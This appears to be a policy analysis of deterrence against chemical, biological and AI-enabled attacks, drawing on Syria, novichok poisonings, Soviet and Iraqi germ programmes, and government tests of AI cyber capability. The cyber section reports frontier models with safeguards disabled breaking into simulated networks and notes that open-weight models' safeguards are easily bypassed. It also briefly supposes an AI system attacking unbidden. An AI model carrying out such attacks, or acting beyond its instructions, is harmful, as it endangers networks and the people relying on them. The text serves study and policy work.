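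Only the three deadliest attacks, fewer than one in a hundred, led other countries to threaten or use force. The second, after Ghouta, was Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, where sarin killed about 100 people and the United States responded with missiles. A chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018 killed about 50 people, and Britain and France joined the American strikes that followed. Foreign governments had in effect set a threshold for the number of deaths, and Assad's forces could stay below it. Syria shifted from sarin towards chlorine partly because it had lost most of its sarin, and the threats may also have contributed.

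Finding out who was responsible took years. The OPCW's first investigators, appointed in 2014, had no authority to name a culprit. From 2015, a joint OPCW-United Nations body could do so, and it blamed the Syrian government for one sarin attack and three chlorine attacks. Russia blocked its renewal in 2017. OPCW members then voted, against Russian opposition, to create a new team. In April 2020 the team blamed Syria's air force for two sarin attacks and a chlorine attack at Ltamenah in March 2017. In January 2023, almost five years after the Douma attack, it blamed the air force for that attack too.

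Western governments struck Syria within days of the chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, because they trusted their own intelligence and did not wait for these findings. The findings mattered more for sanctions and for Syria's standing in the OPCW, which suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. None of these measures stopped Assad from recovering most of the country, and he lost power only when rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

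Islamic State also used chlorine and crude mustard gas in Syria and Iraq between 2015 and 2017, mainly against opposing fighters. A large coalition was already trying to destroy the group, so the threat of punishment for using gas added little deterrence.

Researchers disagree about how much the Syrian war weakened deterrence and the norm against chemical weapons. War on the Rocks' *Syria Hasn’t Degraded Deterrence and Nonproliferation Regimes* argues that deterrence still works and that the wider system of controls is not about to collapse. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) calls the weakening of the norm a critical threat and says international enforcement is inconsistent. Both can be right, because Syria did not use gas against Israel or the United States, which could have punished it severely, but found that it could use small amounts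 against its own people and bear the consequences.

### Salisbury and Navalny

A state may also use a chemical weapon to kill one person and then deny responsibility. On 4 March 2018 Russian agents tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. They used novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Skripal, his daughter and a police officer survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with Skripal, died in July after her partner gave her a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

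Britain blamed Russia within days, but Russia denied responsibility. By the end of the month, more than 20 countries had expelled a total of over 100 Russian diplomats. The OPCW confirmed which poison the attackers had used but did not identify them. In December 2025 a British public inquiry into Sturgess's death concluded that President Putin must have authorised the operation, and Britain imposed sanctions on the entire GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

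The penalties of 2018 did not prevent another poisoning. On 20 August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the leading Russian opposition politician, fell ill on a flight within Russia. After he was evacuated to Berlin, the German government identified a novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed the finding in October. The European Union then imposed sanctions on six senior Russian officials and a research institute. Navalny returned to Russia in 2021 and died in prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands said that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. They blamed the Russian state, which denied killing him.

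Caves and Carus think the response to Salisbury may have surprised the Russian government but added little to the sanctions already in place over Ukraine. Russia has since faced much heavier sanctions for its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it has less to lose from further sanctions over chemical weapons. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers from fortified positions. Russia denies this too.

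A denial can be useful even if it doesn't convince foreign governments. Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) reports that half of Russians doubted that anyone had poisoned Navalny. Denial also lets a government keep claiming to support the ban on chemical weapons, which does it less harm than rejecting the ban openly.

### Lethality, accessibility and concealability

In Syria, the deadlier chemical attacks provoked a military response, so greater lethality made punishment more likely. But having lethal gas gave a state only limited protection. Gas stocks may have deterred gas attacks in Europe after 1939, when bombers could carry the gas to cities, but they did not deter the war.

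Most industrial countries have been able to make mustard gas since the 1920s, but few have used it. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, although declarations can be incomplete, as Syria's was. Terrorists have found chemical weapons harder to use effectively than to obtain, as Aum Shinrikyo did in its sarin attack.

An accessible weapon can also be easier to conceal. Chlorine disperses quickly and many groups could have it, so Syria could blame the rebels for its attacks. Investigators looked towards Russia when Novichok was used because few countries were known to have worked on it. But concealment was not essential in most of these cases. Foreign governments knew that Italy and Iraq were using gas and still did little, so better attribution alone would not have protected the victims.

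A list of gas attacks can't show how well deterrence works without a matching list of wars in which someone considered using gas but held back. Suppose the victim lacks gas in 90 of 100 wars, and attackers use gas in a tenth of wars whether or not the victim has it. There would then be nine gas attacks on victims without gas and only one on a victim with it. The threat of retaliation would seem to be a powerful deterrent even though it made no difference.

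The better evidence comes from leaders who had the same weapons against both opponents who could retaliate and opponents who couldn't, such as Japan's leaders in China and the Pacific, and Saddam in 1991. But even in these cases, the opponents who could retaliate also had better protection, which reduced what an attacker could gain from gas. The record probably also leaves out some poisonings that doctors mistook for natural deaths, so it can't show how often a careful poisoner escapes detection.

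## The record of biological weapons

Biological weapons spread disease or natural toxins. They come closer than any other weapon to combining lethality, accessibility and concealability. In theory, one attack could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, far more countries could make biological weapons than nuclear ones, and both the programme and the attacker could stay hidden. As far as anyone knows, biological attacks have nonetheless been much rarer than gas attacks, which suggests that these properties alone are not enough to make deterrence fail.

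### Estimates of lethality and cost

Koblentz cites two official estimates of what anthrax could do to a city. In 1970 the World Health Organization calculated that 50 kilograms could cause 200,000 casualties in a city the size of Boston. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, later estimated that less than 100 kilograms could cause up to 3 million. The upper end of the OTA estimate is more than 30,000 casualties per kilogram, compared with 4,000 in the earlier one. The gap suggests that such figures depend heavily on assumptions about the weather, the city and how soon people get treatment. Nobody has carried out an attack on anything like this scale.

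The 1969 United Nations comparison put the cost of causing one civilian casualty at $1 with biological weapons and $800 with nuclear weapons. It is even weaker evidence. Its method is unknown, and its figures also count the sick along with the dead and cover only civilians, who rarely have masks or vaccines.

Koblentz also reports an American intelligence estimate that Iraq's biological weapons programme cost $100–200 million. The estimate dates from March 1991, before American intelligence had identified the main factory and four years before Iraq disclosed what it had built. He compares the estimate with the more than $250 million the United States spent over six years vaccinating its forces against anthrax. By January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members, about 3%, had completed the course. He concludes that attack is much cheaper than defence, though he calls such comparisons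 somewhat crude. One problem with this comparison is that Iraq never showed its weapons would work in a war.

The OTA estimated in 1993 that more than 100 countries were capable of developing biological weapons, but far fewer have tried. Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative essay collection, cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of having a biological weapons programme at some time since 1915. The study found that 23 had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Almost half of the suspicions were probably wrong, which matters if suspicion can lead to a preventive attack.

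### Known attacks

Japan is the only country known to have used germ weapons on a large scale in modern times. According to *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* (Pilch and Pomper, 2020), an army doctor, Shiro Ishii, became interested in them in the 1920s, while governments were negotiating the Geneva Protocol. He reasoned that if the world wanted to ban these weapons, Japan would probably benefit from having them.

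Ishii's Unit 731, based in occupied Manchuria, killed more than 10,000 captives in experiments, by a conservative estimate. Its attacks on Chinese soldiers and civilians may have killed several hundred thousand more, though it is hard to separate these deaths from those caused by other wartime epidemics. An attack on Changde in 1941 also infected nearly 10,000 Japanese troops with cholera and killed 1,700 of them. Pilch and Pomper conclude that Japan never developed a reliably effective biological weapon.

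Few of those responsible were punished. The Soviet Union tried 12 Japanese soldiers, but the United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in return for their data.

Later attacks were much smaller. South Africa's apartheid government used biological agents in sabotage and counterinsurgency, and there is evidence that Rhodesia did too. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon made about 750 people ill by contaminating restaurant food. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff and learned of the attack only a year later, when the commune's leader accused some of his followers. Aum Shinrikyo's failed germ attacks also went unnoticed for years, so other attacks have probably gone undetected.

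### Whether germ weapons can deter

To deter an enemy with a weapon, a state must persuade the enemy that retaliation would work. Koblentz doubts that a state can do this with biological weapons. Scientists can calculate what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, but the effects of a germ attack are delayed and hard to predict. States have little experience of using biological weapons and cannot test them realistically without experimenting on people. A state planning a surprise attack can wait for favourable conditions, but a retaliating state may have to act at once.

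Defences make the outcome even less certain. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States began a campaign that vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers against smallpox in case Iraq used it. To prevent such preparations, a state has to keep its weapons secret, but then they deter nobody, as with Iraq's hidden missiles in 1991. Koblentz also cites North Korea, whose leaders reportedly behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because they believed their new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully.

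An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the same objections to a proposal by Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes. Baum had suggested non-contagious biological weapons as an alternative to nuclear arsenals because they could threaten large populations without risking a nuclear winter. The article adds that a government showing off germ weapons would be admitting to breaking international law.

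Susan Martin, whose work Koblentz was answering, agrees that biological weapons have less certain effects than nuclear weapons, and she thinks they are poorly suited to the battlefield. But she argues that retaliation with them could be so destructive that even a small chance of it should deter an attack on a state's vital interests. She thinks that because many states could acquire these weapons, their spread could lead to a "biological revolution" comparable to the nuclear one.

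In the worked case from the first section, the expected loss from retaliation was 68.4 and the left side of the inequality was 15. With those values, deterrence would hold as long as retaliation with germs worked more than about 22% of the time, which supports Martin. If vaccines and drugs reduced the damage by 70%, retaliation would have to work more than about 73% of the time.

Koblentz's argument is in tension with his own point that defence is difficult because there are many possible agents and most vaccines protect against only one. A state might therefore reveal that it had germ weapons without revealing which ones, as the United States advertised its stealth aircraft while hiding how they worked. Koblentz answers that the mere availability of defences would make the state doubt its own ability to retaliate. But deterrence depends more on the enemy's doubts, and the enemy might not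 want to risk its cities on having stockpiled the right vaccine.

No state has tested whether biological weapons work as a deterrent. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* notes that no country openly displays an offensive biological capability, though some have probably broken the ban in secret. Governments may see little deterrent value in these weapons, or may think that admitting to them would be too politically damaging.

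### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, which had a stockpile of nearly 80 tons. He spoke of the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and his government said they had little military use. According to *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, he also hoped to reduce criticism of the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

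Koblentz also stresses that the United States gave up its biological weapons in the hope of limiting how many countries had them, instead of relying on deterring each one. American officials had concluded that these weapons were destructive and accessible enough to pose a serious proliferation threat. The United States already had nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces, so it did not need biological weapons to kill civilians or to deter a biological attack. Weaker countries had more to gain from a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

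A government that wants other countries not to build a weapon has good reason to call it useless. The official statements of 1969 are therefore poor evidence that biological weapons had no military value.

### The Soviet programme and the defectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It has no inspections to check compliance. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, but it greatly expanded its programme in the early 1970s. Much of the work took place in institutes run by Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991.

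In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The Soviet Union moved production to Kazakhstan and continued its biological weapons programme.

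In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were then able to investigate in Sverdlovsk, and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Establishing the cause had taken more than a decade, even though the United States was watching the Soviet Union closely and the source was a fixed military site. An attacker who had left the country would have been harder to trace.

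The best information about the programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Koblentz reports that British and American intelligence then doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet biological warfare facilities. But officials worried that they could not convince others, because their evidence was secret. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992.

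Soviet leaders did not fully control the programme either. In May 1990, under British and American pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop its weapons work. The head of Biopreparat, General Yury Kalinin, inserted a loophole that preserved its funding and then withheld the order from his institutes. A foreign threat might therefore have persuaded Gorbachev without stopping the programme, whereas deterrence theory usually treats a state as a single actor that weighs losses and gains.

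### Iraq's concealment until 1995

Iraq went from research to production in about five years. After its defeat in 1991, it told UN inspectors that it had done only a little research. Its main production plant, al-Hakam, passed for an animal feed factory. By early 1995 the inspectors had learned that Iraq had imported far more supplies for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July Iraq admitted to producing biological agents, but it still denied having put them into weapons. It admitted that too after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August.

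Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years, but in the Gulf War the United States already knew enough to vaccinate some of its troops against Iraq's main agents. Iraq therefore lost some of the advantage of surprise without gaining any deterrent effect from the weapons.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake before the 2003 invasion, when it thought Iraq's biological programme was larger and more advanced than it had been in 1991. After the invasion, the CIA called two trailers the strongest evidence yet of a hidden programme. Other American and British experts disagreed, and the leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons.

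### Why there have been so few attacks

Fear of retaliation may have kept states from using biological weapons against the strongest countries, but it does not explain why they have seldom used them against weak opponents. When Saddam Hussein gassed Shia rebels in March 1991, he also had biological weapons, but there is no good evidence that he used them. They would have been of little use to him because he needed to crush the revolt within days and his own troops were fighting in the same towns.

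Limited usefulness therefore seems a better explanation than deterrence in that case, and it also fits the Japanese losses at Changde. Koblentz warns against taking this explanation too far. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all developed plans for using germ weapons in war, including against targets behind the front line. The number of countries suspected of having a programme rose from four in 1972 to thirteen by 2002. But many such suspicions have been wrong, and a country may build a weapon and later find no good occasion to use it.

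The argument that biological weapons have limited use is strongest for contagious diseases. In a Nuclear Threat Initiative essay, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that an engineered pandemic would be useless for both attack and deterrence because nobody could control where it spread. A state trying to protect its own people first would struggle to hide that it was vaccinating its whole population. Their argument does not apply to anyone who wants the disease to spread everywhere.

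It is harder to tell how much norms matter. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and germs, but governments repeatedly broke the ban on gas, so the legal ban alone cannot explain the difference. Michelle Bentley, another contributor to the collection, thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the taboo against biological weapons, which draws on widespread revulsion at them. The taboo did not stop the Soviet programme, and the proposed ban even encouraged Ishii. But the taboo may have made germ weapons less useful, because it gives governments a reason to hide their programmes, and armies cannot easily train with a weapon that few people are allowed to know about.

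Russia has used chemical weapons in recent years, but Dickinson, Arick and Finch judge from its behaviour that it is less likely to use biological ones (*How the US and Europe can deter and respond to Russia’s chemical*, 2025). The distinction is not always clear, because the Biological Weapons Convention also covers toxins, such as the frog toxin reported in the Navalny case.

The limited usefulness of biological weapons on the battlefield probably explains most of the restraint in using them there. It is much less reassuring about a secret attack on civilians, because a delay between infection and illness helps the attacker escape.

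### Nuclear threats against biological attack

Siegmann notes that the United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks. Pilch and Pomper add India, which promises not to use nuclear weapons first but makes an exception in its 2003 doctrine for major biological or chemical attacks. China's no-first-use promise has no such exception.

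A nuclear threat makes the punishment, R, enormous, so it might deter another state even if attribution were unreliable. But a leader unsure where an outbreak came from would hesitate to kill many people in response, and the attacker would know that. Siegmann also argues that extending nuclear threats to biological attacks would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pilch and Pomper worry most that a government might mistake a natural outbreak for an attack. In 1994, for example, some people suspected terrorism when plague broke out in western India. Suppose there are 50 serious natural outbreaks for every attack, and that suspicious evidence appears after 90% of attacks but only 5% of natural outbreaks. An outbreak with such evidence would then have only about a 26% chance of being an attack. A terrorist group could also stage an attack, or claim that a natural outbreak was one,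 to start a war between two nuclear powers.

Parthemore and Weber argue in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (2021) that the United States should stop using nuclear threats to deter biological attacks. They think it would be safer and more effective to persuade potential attackers that their weapons would fail.

### How denial reduces the attacker's gain

Surveillance, drugs, vaccines and protective equipment reduce an attacker's gain at different stages. Masks and air filters keep people from breathing in the agent. Vaccination before an attack keeps exposed people from falling ill. Surveillance can reveal an outbreak early enough for doctors to treat those already infected and protect others.

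Suppose an undefended attack would be worth 20 to the attacker and cost 4 to prepare. Let d be the chance that the victim detects it in time, t the share of the harm that treatment then prevents, and m the share that masks and filters prevent whether or not anyone has noticed the attack. The attacker's expected gain is

G = 20(1 − m)(1 − d·t) − 4

| Defences (invented values) | m | d | t | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
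| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Moderate detection, good treatment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| The same, with masks and filters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Good detection and treatment, with masks and filters | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Excellent detection and treatment only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Treatment does nothing here unless someone detects the attack, so a large stockpile of drugs is a poor substitute for surveillance. Several fairly good defences can achieve as much as two excellent ones. When G is negative, an attacker that does not fear being struck first does better not to attack, even if it is certain to escape punishment.

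Parthemore and Weber think the COVID-19 pandemic showed that such defences are becoming practical. South Korea developed a diagnostic test in two weeks. One vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months in total instead of more than ten years. From 2011 to 2015, the United States and South Korea held joint exercises called Able Response, partly to make North Korea doubt that a germ attack would succeed.

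However, by Parthemore and Weber's own count, more than 650,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in less than two years. They blame this mostly on political failures and poor use of the available tools. But a would-be attacker would take those failures into account, since they affect what it could expect to achieve. An 11-month wait for a vaccine would also give a fast-spreading disease time to do enormous harm.

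Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection that a policy of denial can backfire if the defences are weak, because it may encourage states and terrorists to seek biological weapons. She would rather persuade them that the weapons are not worth trying to acquire. Denial also works badly against attackers who mainly want to spread fear. The 2001 anthrax letters killed only five people, but they disrupted the Senate and the postal service. An attacker facing a well-prepared country can also choose a different disease or a different country.

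The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2026) at the American National Defense University drew on research, interviews and roundtable discussions for a March 2026 study of biological deterrence, and called for government agencies to combine their expertise and plan together. Diane DiEuliis, who co-wrote the study, and James Giordano argue in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (2026) that denial is reactive, since even the best detectors may miss a new agent and treatments take time to produce and distribute. They would also use intelligence operations, export controls, sanctions and limits on sharing expertise to disrupt weapons programmes and wear down rivals' ability to run them. They acknowledge that such measures could drive programmes further into hiding or hold back useful research.

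Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection, recommend different approaches for states and for other groups. States have too much money and expertise for access controls to stop them, so the aim should be to make biological weapons unattractive to them through openness, better attribution and penalties for violations. Terrorist groups may not respond to such incentives but usually have fewer resources, so keeping materials and expertise out of their reach is more practical.

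All of this depends on institutions that governments have to maintain. War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has moved to shrink or close several offices that deal with unconventional weapons, including one in the Department of Homeland Security and one in the FBI. The National Defense University has downsized the centre that produced the study.

### Pandemics that spread unnoticed

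Most disease surveillance starts with people who feel ill. In his 2022 paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt warns about "stealth" pandemics, which could infect much of the world before anyone noticed. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS, because people usually fall seriously ill only years after infection. Esvelt fears that someone might deliberately release a disease that also goes unnoticed but spreads much more easily. He expects that thousands of people will be able to start a pandemic as biotechnology advances, which would make it unwise to rely on deterring them all.

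He first proposes delaying the spread of this ability, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and discouraging research that identifies dangerous new viruses. To detect a stealth pandemic, he would have laboratories regularly sequence all the genetic material in samples from wastewater and travellers, and look for anything that was becoming more common. Nobody would need to know in advance which disease to look for. If infections doubled every week, detecting them when one person in 10,000 was infected instead of one in 100 would give six to seven weeks' more warning.

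Those weeks would be too few to develop a vaccine, even at the speed achieved in 2020. Esvelt therefore wants governments to stockpile high-quality protective equipment for the workers who keep food, water and electricity running, and to install lights that kill germs in the air of shared buildings. Such defences should work against almost any airborne disease, so an attacker could not easily defeat them by choosing a new disease. But masks help only if people wear them, and people would have no reason to start wearing them in a stealth pandemic until someone had detected it. People infected before then would still need a treatment, which might not exist.

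## Attacks carried out or assisted by AI

Artificial intelligence is a general technology, not a weapon, so its lethality, accessibility and concealability depend on its use. A model that is good at breaking into computer networks may be little help to someone trying to grow bacteria. Deterrence also depends on who is acting, because a threat that deters a government may have no effect on software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether they are worried about humans, humans working with AI systems, or the AI systems themselves.

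### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have rarely killed anyone, though they can have physical effects. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later said that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. More recently, hacks of software used by European supermarkets caused British meat suppliers' fridges to heat up, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). An attack on a power grid could do far more harm, but most cyberattacks are mild enough that a government would hesitate to retaliate with force. Attackers can stay below the level of harm likely to provoke such retaliation, as Syria mostly did when it used chlorine.

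The best public evidence on accessibility comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. It estimates that one range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
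|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the first two ranges come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. It also estimates the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would make the length almost six times greater in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight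 hours or more, so the figures for the strongest models are very uncertain.

Zero Energy is a harder test than the earlier ranges, which had weak defences. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate on this range could be as low as about 78%.

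Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets or better tools might improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would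 help a human attacker.

Low costs could make smaller organisations worth attacking. Suppose a criminal's attempt on a company has a 1% chance of success. If an attempt costs $168, it is profitable if the expected ransom is above $16,800. If it instead takes a human expert 40 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000, and the ransom has to be above $400,000. Many small organisations could pay the first ransom but not the second.

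The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that they exploited old weaknesses and did nothing beyond the reach of ordinary attackers. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the many-actors formula, these changes raise q, the chance that each actor attacks, more than n, the number of actors.

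It may be easier to tell that an attacker used AI than to identify the attacker. On 26 November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, detected an intrusion and took some of its services offline. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called it an AI-enabled attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that he cited the attack's speed and nature but did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or acted by itself. His office said only that these features suggested the use of AI. The government had not named a culprit by early December, and a fast attack could come from a criminal gang, a foreign state or an AI system that nobody had told to attack.

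### How quickly open-weight models catch up

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

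The estimate comes from matching each open-weight model with the older closed model that performs most like it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February on short tasks, and about as well as a closed model from November 2025 on the ranges. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The open-weight models also cost less to run. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

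GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would appear between about January and April 2027. But AISI does not know whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in ability. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model yet at these tasks but far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

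Better safeguards would achieve less on open-weight models than on closed ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. After release, the developer cannot ban a user or withdraw the model, and governments cannot recover every copy as they might recover a stolen bomb. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives defenders a few months to practice deterrence by denial, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can use similar abilities without restriction.

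### Biological and chemical weapons

AI models first matched AISI's panel of PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later beat it by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They have also become better than experts at suggesting how to fix experiments that go wrong. If that advice works in practice, it might replace some of the hands-on skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, though someone would still have to carry out the experiments.

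Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (roughly five) completed the whole workflow. The difference was not statistically significant.

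With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By a rough calculation from these numbers, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to almost tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they had not planned, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

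Small improvements can compound over several tasks. If a project needed three such tasks and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. But the two ends of the interval would give factors of about 0.4 and 18, a range too wide to be of much use in judging the danger.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026. The null result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make laboratory work easy for most beginners, but weak evidence about what newer models can do.

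Experts expect AI to give the most help to people who already have some training. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed specialists about how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years, and summarised the answers by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". In biology, they expect the most help to go to mid-level actors, such as scientists who know the field but have never made a weapon, and to state programmes designing new agents. A trial with novices cannot measure how much AI would help trained people.

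Bajema and Zarka argue that AI could speed up the design of nuclear weapons or improve enrichment, but cannot produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It might therefore help a state with a nuclear programme finish a bomb sooner, without making one any more accessible to a group that lacks the material. They expect AI to help only modestly with chemical weapons, partly because existing methods already work.

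These are opinions, not measurements. Between 29 and 53 people answered each of the main questions on biological weapons, and between 17 and 34 answered those on chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. The study also predates the models of 2026 and warns that the situation could change quickly, especially if AI systems learn to control laboratory robots.

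AI could make biological weapons deadlier by helping scientists design new agents, but a design still has to work in a living organism, and computer models are poor at predicting whether it will. The experts interviewed for the study also thought that analysts overestimate how original attackers are. Most past attackers have preferred methods they knew.

AI's effect on concealment has had less attention. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to reduce the number of people some projects need, and smaller teams are easier to keep secret. This could matter a good deal, because defectors supplied the best information about the Soviet germ programme. If each member of a project had an independent 5% chance of revealing it, a team of 20 would have a 64% chance of exposure and a team of five only 23%. AI could also help an attacker after an outbreak by producing false stories about the disease's origin. *Preserving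 security in a world with powerful AI* warns that such disinformation could hide who was responsible, especially if symptoms were slow to appear.

### Drones and the attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used cheap, hidden weapons against part of a nuclear power's strategic forces. Its security service had smuggled small drones into Russia and hidden them in trucks parked near several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones flew out of the trucks and struck bombers on the ground. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that they hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

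Even at $5,000 each, the drones would have cost less than $600,000 in total. A single strategic bomber is worth many times that, and Russia no longer makes some of the types it lost. But the operation was less accessible than the price of the drones suggests. Ukraine's security service spent about 18 months preparing it and had to run a secret network inside Russia. Few of the many armed groups that can buy or build drones could match that preparation or run such a network.

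AI seems to have played only a supporting role. Ukrainian officials said that human pilots steered the drones remotely, about one pilot per drone, and that software could take over if the connection failed. Drones that find their own targets would let a few people launch hundreds at once. Each drone would still carry only a small explosive, but the lethality of a single attack would no longer depend on how many trained pilots the attacker had.

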